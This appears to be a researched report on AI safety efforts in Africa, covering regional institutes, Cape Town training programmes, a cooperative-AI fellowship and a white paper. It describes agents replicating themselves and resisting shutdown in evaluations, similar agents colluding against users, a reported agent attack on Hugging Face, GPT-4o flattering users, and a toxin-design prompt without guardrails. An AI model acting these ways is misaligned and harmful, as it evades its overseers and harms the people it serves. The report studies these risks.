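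Besides ILINA, the brief names Action Lab Africa and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg as centres to build on. In choosing a host, the council would have to consider speed, autonomy, closeness to policymakers and the ability to recruit good people, some of which conflict. For example, a unit inside a ministry could brief the minister the same day but might hesitate to publish a finding that a project the minister supported was unsafe, while a university could publish freely but might wait months for an official to read the result.

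The council is a more serious problem. Its agenda was not yet public, and the brief predicted that it would focus on growth and avoid heavy regulation. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, described the council's purpose as helping the continent use AI to transform its economies and societies. A safety team inside the council might have to criticise projects that the council exists to promote. Smart Africa is also an alliance, not a regulator, so if the taskforce found that a model failed its standards, national governments would still have to order companies to fix or withdraw it.

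### Hospitals and electricity

Many African leaders would say that preparing for highly capable AI can wait. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman quoted by Iluobe and Selvan, said in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while so many people lack electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. Elumelu's remark counts against spending on AI as much as against spending on safety, so it doesn't help a government that has already decided to adopt the technology. Abiy's remark is harder to answer because it implies that caution itself could keep people poor. Wiaterek has acknowledged this danger too. *New Global Governance Window* describes the injustice of slowing AI tools that could help distribute vaccines or raise crop yields.

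A small expert group costs little compared with a health budget, but the people to staff it are scarce. If a ministry has three officials who understand machine learning and one of them spends a year studying systems that may arrive in 2032, that official is not writing rules for the lending apps people use today.

Iluobe and Selvan also point out that early choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. A government that signs a ten-year contract with one supplier in 2026 may have few options left when it learns in 2030 what the supplier's systems can do. The organiser in Ibadan writes in *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* that frontier AI is arriving now, whether or not African institutions are ready.

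Pooling experts also lowers the cost. Ten people shared among Smart Africa's 40 members would amount to a quarter of a post per country. Some preparation is useful however AI develops. A backup for mobile payments, for example, helps during a power cut or an ordinary cyberattack as well as an attack by an AI agent. The objection is stronger against research on how AI systems might escape human control, because that research has few side benefits for a health or energy ministry and better-funded laboratories abroad already do it. African governments therefore have much less reason to fund this research, though they have good reason to follow it.

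### How much leverage African states have

African states have little obvious leverage over the companies that build frontier models. According to Tech Policy Press' *The dangers of imposing Global North approaches to AI governance*, 101 of the 109 most important machine-learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China. Those figures are a few years old, but those regions still lead Africa. *From Divide to Delivery*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the continent's share of global data-centre capacity below 1%, although 18% of the world's people live there.

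Abungu had already tried to answer this objection in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), which identified four ways Global South countries could matter. They could host the data centres or supercomputers that train advanced models. They could regulate the workers who rate a model's answers so that developers can adjust its behaviour. They could control what local developers do with powerful models that companies release freely. And they could shape international rules. The paper names mainly India, Singapore and Brazil as potentially influential.

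The first of these is weak for most African states because the continent has a tiny share of the world's data centres. Regulating the raters is more plausible, but a developer could move the work to another country or rely more on a method the 2024 paper describes, in which a written set of principles and another AI system replace much of the human rating. Control over freely available models matters to the rest of the world because a dangerous adaptation could come from anywhere. But it gives an African government nothing to bargain with in talks with OpenAI, so it is better described as a responsibility than as leverage.

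International rules are the best prospect. Africa's 54 states make up more than a quarter of the United Nations' members, and developing countries have changed global rules before, arguing in disputes over drug patents that public health mattered more than intellectual property. But in those disputes, poorer countries mostly wanted permission to do something themselves, such as make or import cheap medicines. In AI they would be asking foreign companies to hold back, which is harder to win by a vote.

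The same votes could also work against stricter safety. Abungu, Malonza and Adan ask what would happen if Global South countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development. African strategies emphasise growth so strongly that these governments may well demand faster access instead. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing gives them some bargaining power, since CSIS's *An Open Door* warns that American export controls could push developing countries towards China. But governments will probably use that power to ask for chips before they ask for safety tests.

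Taking part in technical meetings doesn't bring much control either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of safety institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no published record of them running the models. The study relied on documents, which may leave out some of the work. Even so, the finding is awkward for the Brookings proposal, which Wiaterek also co-wrote, because a taskforce that supplied only languages and test questions would still depend on others for its results.

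The objection weakens the call for coalitions more than the rest of the argument. If African governments cannot influence what companies build, backups, emergency plans and local tests become more important, since nobody else will provide them.

### Orembo's objection

In her Tech Policy Press article of July 2026, Orembo questions what governments would be preparing for. She leads international engagement at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She wrote the article after the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, where delegates discussed how to make national safety rules compatible. In her view, they skipped the question of what counts as a safety problem.

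She argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm where people use it, because deployment risk depends on the setting. One of her examples comes from a United Nations scientific panel, which found that AI systems had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would not reveal this error, nor would testing it only in English. She also describes credit-scoring systems that exclude informal workers and welfare systems that offer no appeal.

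Orembo argues that safety rules often assume a "safe background" of working courts, regulators and journalists. Suppose a company publishes a report showing that its lending model rejects most market traders. In one country, a newspaper covers the story and a regulator opens a case. In another, the same report leads to no action because nobody has the authority or the staff to respond, and the traders are still refused.

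Specialists in frontier risk largely accept that their tests have limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes test results as difficult to link to real-world harm, partly because most tests examine one model in isolation and few involve representative groups of people. According to the Singapore Consensus, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how far its GPT-4o model flattered users, and the model later affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

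African deployments also appear to differ from the ones researchers usually study. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports thirteen assessments of AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific, conducted with the German development agency GIZ. One system was a Ugandan chatbot that summarised public audit reports, and another estimated coffee yields from photographs. Studies in richer countries more often examine social media and general-purpose chatbots. The assessed systems came from GIZ's partners and are not a random sample of African AI, so the cases show what some tests overlook but not how common each kind of harm is.

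*Whose Safety?* (2026) raises a different criticism, that the AI safety literature it reviewed makes no attempt to address anti-Black racism. Testing a model in more places would not answer this criticism if the testers never looked for racial harm.

None of this makes frontier tests unnecessary, and Orembo accepts that the worries behind them are legitimate. Like Thigo, she calls some everyday harms "existential", meaning that they slowly ruin lives and livelihoods, not that they could end humanity.

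Orembo and Abungu both think Africa needs its own capacity to test foreign models, and both prefer a regional body because most countries could not afford a full institute. Orembo would run the regional body through the African Union and give civil society groups a central role, since they often hear about harm before officials do. *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), from her organisation, Research ICT Africa, had drawn attention to earlier calls for an African institute. Segun and colleagues, who define safety more broadly than Abungu does, also want an African institute.

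Ireri and colleagues, who include Abungu and Okolo, bring the two positions closer. They accept that tests from one setting may fail in another, much as Orembo argues, but their subject is severe harm. They define this as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage equal to 5% of a country's GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own economic thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars. In a small country with a GDP of $20 billion, a loss of $1 billion would count as severe under the African definition, while the companies' threshold would be at least ten times the country's annual GDP.

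As in ILINA's threat-modelling projects, harm on that scale must require frontier AI. Ireri and colleagues add that the harm must arrive too quickly for people and governments to cope. An AI agent that brought down a national payments network might meet both conditions, while a credit-scoring system that slowly shut traders out of borrowing would meet neither. A regional institute with a dozen staff could not examine everything. Orembo would probably have it start with the credit-scoring system, while Ireri and Abungu would have it start with the payments network.

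## AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town

An African institute would need people who can design and run tests of AI models, whether it started with credit scores or payment networks. AI Safety South Africa, a small organisation in Cape Town, has trained some. It teaches courses, has built evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute and, in early 2026, ran a three-month research fellowship for ten people. Most of the fellows came from outside Africa, so it is unclear how much the fellowship added to the continent's expertise.

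### Three names

The group began as AI Safety Cape Town. Leo Hyams, a machine-learning engineer, described himself as the group's co-founder and head of operations in an early profile on the crowdfunding site Manifund. He also tried to raise money there for the teaching assistants on one of the group's courses. He and Benjamin Sturgeon, who spoke at the 2023 workshop, gave a talk at the group's first community update about how a large safety conference had changed their strategy. Hyams is now executive director, and Sturgeon became strategic director.

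By June 2025 the group had changed its name to AI Safety South Africa. Its course application form that month offered classes in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg and Pretoria, so its original name had probably become too narrow.

Its donation page now has a third name at the top, Cape Institute for Safe AI. The description is identical to the one on the earlier AI Safety South Africa version, and both versions name Ashgro Inc as host, so this is the same organisation. The page doesn't give a date or reason for the change. The group's main partner in the fellowship still used the old name on 8 June 2026, and so did Hyams on his own profile about six months after the fellowship ended, so the new name is probably recent and the group may not have adopted it everywhere. It is not a state-backed institute like Britain's.

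Hyams describes the group's focus as "global catastrophic risk from advanced AI", but its public message is broader. TimesLIVE's *Innovate Africa* (2025), a short article about an interview with him, mentions biased systems and unchecked automation, and says the group wants African businesses, regulators and communities to have a say before others make the decisions. The coverage was friendly, as the interviewer, Kieno Kammies, co-founded Innovation City Cape Town, where the group has held its community updates.

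### Courses and a camp

In mid-2025 the group offered 12-week courses on alignment and on governance, and a 10-week course on the economic impact of AI. It had already run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, according to the fellowship's fundraising page on Manifund. That is many more people than the organiser in Ibadan thought were working on AI safety in all of Africa, though people who take an introductory course aren't necessarily researchers. According to the same page, Hyams has helped at least ten people move into the field, including a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, which runs safety courses. The page, which was written to raise money, doesn't name them.

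The regular community is smaller. Fifteen people went to the first community update, and the same number went to the one at the end of 2025. The programme for the later event, *Community Update & Lightning Talks*, included a talk by Brendon Chikavanga on steering a language model by editing a single "thought". Karabo Mokoena spoke on why South Africa should adopt only a few parts of the EU's AI Act, a topic close to a question that ILINA set its fellows. The group also has a WhatsApp chat and organised a Cape Town site for AI Safety South Africa's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, a weekend event for building safety tools, evaluations and policy research.

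Condor Camp South Africa was more intensive, bringing 24 people together for a week in November 2024. Its organisers had more help from South African collaborators than they had planned, and they reported the results on Manifund. Six participants started AI safety groups at their universities, four at Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and two at Stellenbosch. The organisers call these the first university groups of their kind. Eight participants applied for entry-level positions and passed the initial screening, and two of them got further. Two participants worked on evaluations for the British institute through the Cape Town group.

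The organisers also asked participants what was keeping them out of the field. At the start of the week, 15 named a lack of knowledge, and by the end only 8 did. The number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10, presumably because participants had learned how few paid posts there were. Participants rated the camp 4.71 out of 5, but judging by the percentages in the report, only 18 people answered some of the rating questions, and those who didn't respond may have been less enthusiastic. The student groups are better evidence that the camp had an effect, although the report doesn't establish how long they lasted.

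### Cheaper tests for dangerous abilities

Jaco du Toit, a computer scientist from Cape Town, attended the camp and within about two months was working on evaluations for the British institute. The institute was offering outsiders bounties, or fixed payments, for building new tests of AI agents. Hyams led a team of four that completed four tests. At the first community update, du Toit and a colleague, Noah de Nicola, presented the team's work on autonomous capabilities, meaning what an agent can do without human direction.

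At the end of 2025, du Toit spoke about cheaper ways to test for autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent with this ability could copy itself to other computers, obtain the resources to keep running, and adjust when people tried to stop it. Testing for the whole ability is slow and expensive because the agent has to complete a long series of steps in an environment that testers must build and keep secure. A cheaper test can use a proxy, which is a shorter task whose result predicts how the agent would do on the long one.

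Researchers can check whether a proxy works by giving several models both the short and the long test and comparing the scores. If the models that do well on one also do well on the other, the short test can serve as an early warning for the next model. But the prediction matters most for models more capable than any in the comparison, and the relationship may not hold for them. If every existing model fails the long test, there are also no successes to predict. A proxy is therefore more useful for deciding which models need the full test than for declaring a model safe.

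Tests that need little computing power are a sensible speciality for a group in a region where it is as scarce as Chege described. Hyams was lead author of a related paper, "Precursors, Proxies and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks", at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The British institute also awarded the group a grant for research on evaluation methods. The bounties gave South Africans experience of building tests, but they did not give any African government its own testing programme, because the customer was the British institute.

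### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship

Most evaluations test one agent at a time, but agents increasingly deal with each other. Two shopping agents that each behave well alone might learn to keep prices high together. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI agents and people can reach outcomes that are good for all of them, and what happens when they don't. In September 2025, the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* invited applications for a three-month fellowship on the subject, open to anyone from outstanding undergraduates to professors who wanted to change field. The fellowship covered collusion between agents, tools to help people cooperate, and gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose control of their societies as AI takes over more work and decisions.

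AI Safety South Africa ran the programme from January to April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, provided money, research oversight and many of the mentors. Principles of Intelligence (also known as PIBBSS), which already ran similar fellowships, contributed its methods, and the university's AI Initiative was the fourth partner. More than 1,000 people applied. The organisers had hoped for 12 to 15 fellows and took ten, or around 1 in 100 applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The acceptance rate was low partly because the programme was open to applicants worldwide and offered flights, accommodation and a stipend.

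The Foundation names eight mentors, all working outside Africa, including Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Research managers in Cape Town, including Claude Formanek, a South African doctoral student, gave the fellows day-to-day guidance and career advice. The programme began with a retreat and ended with a showcase at the university for more than 80 guests.

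On 27 March the fellows also presented their work at Stellenbosch University, in a workshop that AI Safety South Africa held with the university's Policy Innovation Lab. Researchers from the Lab spoke too. Gray Manicom studies the inner workings of AI models to find ways of adapting them to African contexts. Willem Fourie and Isabel Ray presented a framework that splits the moral judgements built into a model into separate parts, so that outsiders can inspect them. In the same session as the fellows, Yves Bicker described studying helpful dispositions in agents with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

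### Habermolt

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) starts from the familiar problem that few people have time to sit in citizens' assemblies. Agents could attend for everyone else, provided each agent says what its user would have said.

The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes. It then checks the open debates at intervals the user chooses, joins those it judges its notes sufficient for, and writes an opinion. It can also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the site finds the winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs and works even when the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Users can correct their agent at any time, and the site then recalculates the result.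 A weekly email shows each user the recent action most likely to have misrepresented them.

By the time Low and colleagues wrote their paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions less alike. The agents seem to have partly replaced their users' views with the language model's tendencies, although the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

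Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' views, but they were vague. Asking a single model to read all the opinions and be specific gave the most practical statements. It is unclear how well these represented the group, because two AI judges disagreed. One judge preferred them to a baseline statement on behalf of 26% of the agents that gave a clear verdict, and the other did so on behalf of 87%. The users themselves did not judge the statements.

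The more serious problem is that people rarely checked their agents' opinions. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, 8 had revised one. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked. Correcting an agent's notes doesn't change the opinions it has already submitted, so users with the most active agents have the most to correct. Low and colleagues warn that such a system could distort a group's decision while appearing to have wide participation. A government that used one for public consultation could receive thousands of opinions that nobody had read, not even the people they were attributed to.

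### When an agent should share a secret

Omer Abead, whose surname the Policy Innovation Lab spells Ebead, worked on a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Suppose an employee's AI assistant has been told that the employee has chemotherapy on Tuesdays. When arranging a meeting with a manager's assistant, it should say that the employee is unavailable on Tuesday without giving the reason. When arranging sick leave with the human resources department, it may have to give the reason. An agent that never shared anything would get full marks on a test that only counted leaks, so a good test must also penalise agents for withholding information that the other side needs.

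Two studies by other researchers suggest that current agents find this hard. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) gave agents in simulated workplaces different private facts and rules about what they could share and where. It scored them on whether they shared what others needed, asked the right person for what they lacked, and respected privacy. The best of six models scored 0.62 out of 1. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents which kept information private in short, isolated tests gave it away much more often in long-running environments with other agents. This finding supports the premise of Abead's project.

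### Cooperation between similar agents

Akash Kundu's project was about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used a version with these points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
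| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets one more point by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2.

Now suppose A and B are AI agents that reason alike, so that if A changes its mind, B makes the same change with probability *s*. If both are defecting and A switches to cooperation, A gets 2 points with probability *s* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*s*. This is more than the 1 point it already has if *s* is above 50%. At 60%, for example, A can expect 1.2 points. If both are cooperating and A switches to defection, it gets 1 point with probability *s* and 3 otherwise. At 60% this averages 1.8 points, less than the 2 it already has, but at 40% it averages 2.2, so A would defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when *s* is above 50%, meaning that neither agent expects to gain by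 switching once it takes their similarity into account. The threshold depends on the stakes. If each agent gains three extra points whenever the other cooperates, the threshold falls to 20%.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists think A should treat its own choice as evidence of what B will do. Causal decision theorists reply that A should defect however similar the players are, because A's choice has no effect on B's. Kundu and colleagues leave the dispute open and study what language models do when told how similar the other player is.

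They tested nine models, with ten trials at each level of similarity. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and its stated reason was often that the other agent decides for itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and stopped cooperating altogether as similarity rose further. The older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

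The researchers told five of the models which test the similarity figure came from, but this made little difference. Only two identified a figure based on random dice rolls or coin tosses as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. A dishonest agent could therefore exploit a partner that relied on a made-up score, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use similarity to make agents cooperate.

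Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores and had the models play each other. When the scores came from a test of expert knowledge, on which the models gave very different answers, the players averaged 1.02 points, barely more than if everyone had defected. When the models instead judged each other's similarity from the answers and explanations on the same test, they rated themselves as much more alike than their answers justified, and so averaged 1.62 points.

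Cooperation between agents can also harm everyone else. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users. Three months after the fellowship ended, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows why researchers need to know what makes agents work together, though these agents may have cooperated for reasons other than similarity.

### How far the fellowship builds African capacity

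The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The Foundation doesn't say how many came from each country, but with ten fellows from eight countries, at most four can have come from South Africa and Sudan combined. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, said that at least 30% of the fellows would be South African. That would mean three, the most that the list of countries allows. The listing's text is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence that the organisers promised this.

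The organisers had two aims that sometimes conflict. They wanted to open a path into the field for African researchers and meet a growing demand for them at South African universities. They also wanted to make Cape Town a global centre for AI safety, with lower costs than Britain or the United States. A fellow from Switzerland who goes home in April helps with the second aim but may do little for the first. The competition was open worldwide, so people who had just finished one of the group's courses were up against applicants from Oxford and Stanford. The courses give South African beginners a good introduction, but the fellowship is a big step up from them.

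Still, an all-African cohort would not necessarily have built more local expertise. The fellows from South Africa could work with leading researchers without emigrating, which is hard to arrange by other means. Some of the experience also stayed with the staff. Formanek wrote in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* that he was committed to building AI expertise in South Africa, his home country. He has since helped to supervise an international programme and co-authored the Habermolt paper. If he and his colleagues keep running programmes in Cape Town, that could matter more than where the first ten fellows live.

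None of the three projects is specifically about Africa, and at the Stellenbosch workshop the host's own researcher gave the talk on African contexts. This matters less than it may seem because the projects' methods can be used in African settings. Someone who has built an English-language privacy test for AI agents could build one for a Kenyan clinic, although they would need a reason to do it and would probably need to be paid.

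The research produced results quickly. The Habermolt paper came out in May 2026 and Kundu's in August. There is less evidence about careers. Hyams called the outcomes "phenomenal" and expects people to look back on the fellowship as a turning point for AI safety in Cape Town. The Foundation published an impact report, but in its article about the fellowship it names nobody who took a research post in Africa afterwards. According to the AI-generated listing, fellows might be able to continue at the University of Cape Town's safety hub, but those from abroad would need visitor visas, which the programme would not sponsor. If so, foreign fellows who wanted to stay and work would have had to find an employer willing to help.

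The clearest sign so far of a lasting effect is that PIBBSS, one of the partners, is due to return to Cape Town for its first winter fellowship, from November 2026 to February 2027. It will have about 20 researchers, twice as many as the first programme. The fellowship is aimed at people with doctorates or comparable research experience and is open to applicants from every country. The announcement mentions no places reserved for Africans and no role for AI Safety South Africa, so Cape Town may host more AI safety research without many more South Africans doing it.

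## The white paper on an African safety agenda and the University of Cape Town hub

The University of Cape Town, a partner in the 2026 fellowship, also hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, whose plans give much more weight to social harm. It runs the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. Shortly before the hub opened, the Center led the white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which makes recommendations to African governments. The hub has since taken on a few of them.

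Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance in early 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Center's mission is to reduce global inequalities that AI makes worse, so its starting point is closer to Orembo's than to ILINA's. Its best-known product is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries' efforts to protect human rights from harmful AI. UNESCO appointed the Center to assess how ready nine African countries were to adopt AI ethically. Adams was a lead drafter of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025).

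The Center is small, with a team of 13. Adams writes in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) that the Center's senior researcher Samuel Segun led the white paper, and that a partnership with the university and a multi-year grant for the hub followed. Seven of the paper's 25 authors worked at the Center. Another was Jonathan Shock, who leads the UCT AI Initiative, which hosts the hub. Another worked for Canada's International Development Research Centre, which helps pay for the hub. The paper lists these affiliations. The grant is weak evidence that the paper persuaded anyone, because an employee of the funder had helped write it.

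### What the white paper counts as safety

Segun and colleagues describe AI safety as a scientific field that deals with the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier models. They treat it as socio-technical, meaning that safety depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on its software. For example, if a fraud detector wrongly freezes one bank account in a hundred, the error is a nuisance for customers who can walk to a branch to fix it, but it can leave a family without food money if the nearest branch is a day's travel away.

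The definition mentions only frontier models, but many of the examples involve older or simpler technology, such as facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo and a telephone company's customer service chatbot. In practice, Segun and colleagues are writing about AI in general. This scope covers most of the harm that Africans already experience from AI, but it is so broad, ranging from electronic waste to human extinction, that it gives a small institute little help in choosing where to start.

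They sort the risks into three categories from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Segun and colleagues describe a self-styled youth organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts around Ghana's presidential election. The case is well documented because OpenAI reported it and banned the organisation's accounts, though there is no evidence that the comments changed any votes. The claim that altered audio and bots worsened ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election has weaker support, because the reference for it is a BBC article about misinformation over academic qualifications.

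Malfunction means that a system fails at its job. In 2020, Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time, according to the white paper. During the Tigray War in Ethiopia, the company's moderation failed to flag hate speech and violent content. Changing how strict the software was would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other, so Meta needed software that was better at interpreting the languages and the conflicts.

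Systemic risks come from AI's wider effects on society and the environment. AI companies replace their hardware often, and discarded electronics from around the world can end up in places such as the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, which receives an estimated 15,000 tons. Only 11 African countries have a law or policy on electronic waste. Segun and colleagues don't estimate how much of this waste comes from AI equipment, and most of it is probably phones, televisions and ordinary computers.

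The paper also discusses dependence on foreign powers, which the three categories don't capture well. Segun and colleagues point to Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and to a 2020 report alleging that China eavesdropped on the African Union's headquarters through cameras Huawei had provided, and shared what it learned with Chinese companies in Africa. The Chinese government denied this. Segun and colleagues argue that the continent's colonial history gives it every reason to want control over its own technology. This concern is probably the most distinctive part of the paper, since disinformation and biased software are problems almost everywhere.

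Catastrophic risk gets much less space. One heading includes the words "loss of control", but the examples under it are about military technology and armed groups. For instance, insurgents who attack bases in Nigeria and Mali might capture AI-enabled weapons. None involves an AI system escaping its operators' control. The paper also divides risks into immediate and remote, and classes the potentially catastrophic ones as remote. That was questionable even in August 2025. Abungu, one of the 25 authors, had argued eight months earlier that highly capable AI would probably arrive within five to ten years, when many of the officials who read the paper will still be in their jobs.

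The paper hardly mentions biological weapons, but they came up in the Center's webinar about it on 9 September 2025. According to Research ICT Africa, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described how he had prompted an AI system, Moremi Bio Agent, to design toxic substances without safety guardrails. He argued that governments should act before someone misuses AI in this way, because they may not get the chance afterwards. Designing a toxin on a computer is only one step towards making and spreading it, so his work doesn't show that an amateur could carry out an attack. But ILINA's fellows study this kind of frontier risk, and here it was on the agenda of an organisation that usually works on inequality.

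### How the Center counted 26.8%

The white paper reports that 26.8% of the African states measured showed concrete activity on AI safety, a figure from the first edition of the Center's index. Researchers collected evidence from November 2021 to November 2023 on 19 areas of responsible AI, including "Safety, accuracy and reliability", in 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa.

For each country, they looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions and initiatives by non-state actors. They counted a country as active if they found at least one kind, which they did for 11 of the 41 African countries (26.8%). Africa's average score in this area was the lowest of any region.

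This test was easy to pass, since a single initiative by a university or charity was enough, even if the government had done nothing. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of evidence, and the framework that Segun and colleagues cite is a passage in its Digital Masterplan. The passage calls for a future national AI plan that would make sure systems are safe, so it is generous to count it as concrete activity.

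The white paper also describes efforts in four other countries, none of them specifically about frontier models. Ghana's government was drafting a policy framework, and Rwanda had an AI policy that suggested rules for buying trustworthy systems. Morocco's National Human Rights Council had published a report on AI and citizenship, and a scientific committee was responsible for carrying out its recommendations. In 2024, South Africa published a draft framework with a provisional section on safety and security, too late for the index.

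The index also left out at least 13 African states. If none of them had done anything, the share for all 54 would be about 20%. But the data are three to five years old, and OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists at least eight countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, that adopted national AI strategies in 2024 or 2025. The current share is probably higher than 26.8%, though Iluobe and Selvan found that such strategies focus far more on development than on safety. The Center scheduled a second edition of the index for July 2026, with evidence from more than 150 researchers.

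African governments can apply some existing laws to AI. According to the white paper, 36 of the 54 states have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Enforcement is often poor, but even without an AI act, a regulator could use a data protection law against a health app that leaks patients' records. That law would not help the regulator make an American company test its model for biological misuse.

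### The five proposals

Segun and colleagues recommend that African governments and their partners:

1. base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to social and economic harm
2. set up an African AI Safety Institute
3. teach the public about AI through free online courses, school lessons and media campaigns
4. build an early-warning system for fake content and mass manipulation, with benchmarks for more than 25 African languages
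5. hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security for all 55 member states.

Basing policy on human rights is more a principle than a specific project, and its success would be hard to measure. Public education is the easiest to start, and the Center has already done some of it through a free online course that more than 1,000 people registered for. The need is much larger. A survey the Center commissioned, based on 3,095 interviews, found that around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited understanding of what "AI" refers to.

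The forum builds on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which already promised an annual safety conference. Segun and colleagues would give the forum a mandate of at least ten years and have it publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps in regulation. More ambitiously, they want it to negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of the whole continent. This would give African states some of the bargaining power they lack individually, but they also compete for the same companies' money, and a government with a large offer has a strong reason to make its own deal. In 2024, for example, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya.

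### Could Africa run an AI safety institute?

In 2024, Rumman Chowdhury had called for an AI safety institute in Africa, and Brookings had published the plan for a regional taskforce three months before the white paper. Segun and colleagues want their institute to test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and help governments write policy. They also want it to secure enough computing power to run automated evaluations of frontier models. They don't name a host or give a budget or start date.

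Testing African models is the more manageable job. Five people with laptops and help from a few nurses could check whether a Kenyan health chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili. The developer would be nearby and might welcome free testing. But many African products run on foreign models, so the local developer could not fix some of the faults.

For many tests of frontier models, a lack of computing power is a less serious obstacle than Segun and colleagues suggest. A company runs its model on its own machines, and anyone with an account can pay to send the model thousands of questions over the internet. An institute would need its own powerful hardware mainly to test downloadable models, for instance to find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and it could rent machines for some of this work.

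Access to models is a bigger problem. Testing is most useful before a model's release, when the developer decides who can test it. The British and American institutes have had agreements with leading companies, which have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with both governments. An African institute would have less to offer, although Chege's idea of exchanging language tests for access might work.

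It would also have to find staff in a community where ILINA, AI Safety South Africa and the hub already compete for the same few people. Its supporters disagree on who should run it. The Brookings brief favoured the Africa AI Council, while Orembo, in her Tech Policy Press article, preferred the African Union. At the Center's webinar, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa called for an institute with a transnational structure. He also warned that technical fixes such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, would not be enough. A body with a mandate from 55 governments would have more influence than a university centre, but it might take years to negotiate.

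If one government or large funder committed to it, an institute with around ten staff looks feasible within two or three years. It could test local models and run language tests on foreign ones, but examining unreleased frontier models, as Britain's institute does, is not realistic on that timescale.

### Benchmarks and early warnings in 25 languages

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a way of scoring the answers. To test whether software recognises incitement in Oromo, speakers of the language would collect posts, mark the ones that incite violence, and compare their marks with the software's. If each language needed 1,000 posts and three people judged every post, 25 languages would require 75,000 judgements. At two minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Even if the work took ten times as long, a medium-sized research grant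 could cover it.

Finding the right judges would be harder. People who incite violence often use code words, and a speaker from another region may see only a remark about weeds or insects. Masakhane, the African language network, is one of the hub's partners and has the contacts to help find judges. The items also go out of date as slang changes, and companies may train their models on any public test, so someone would have to pay for new items every year.

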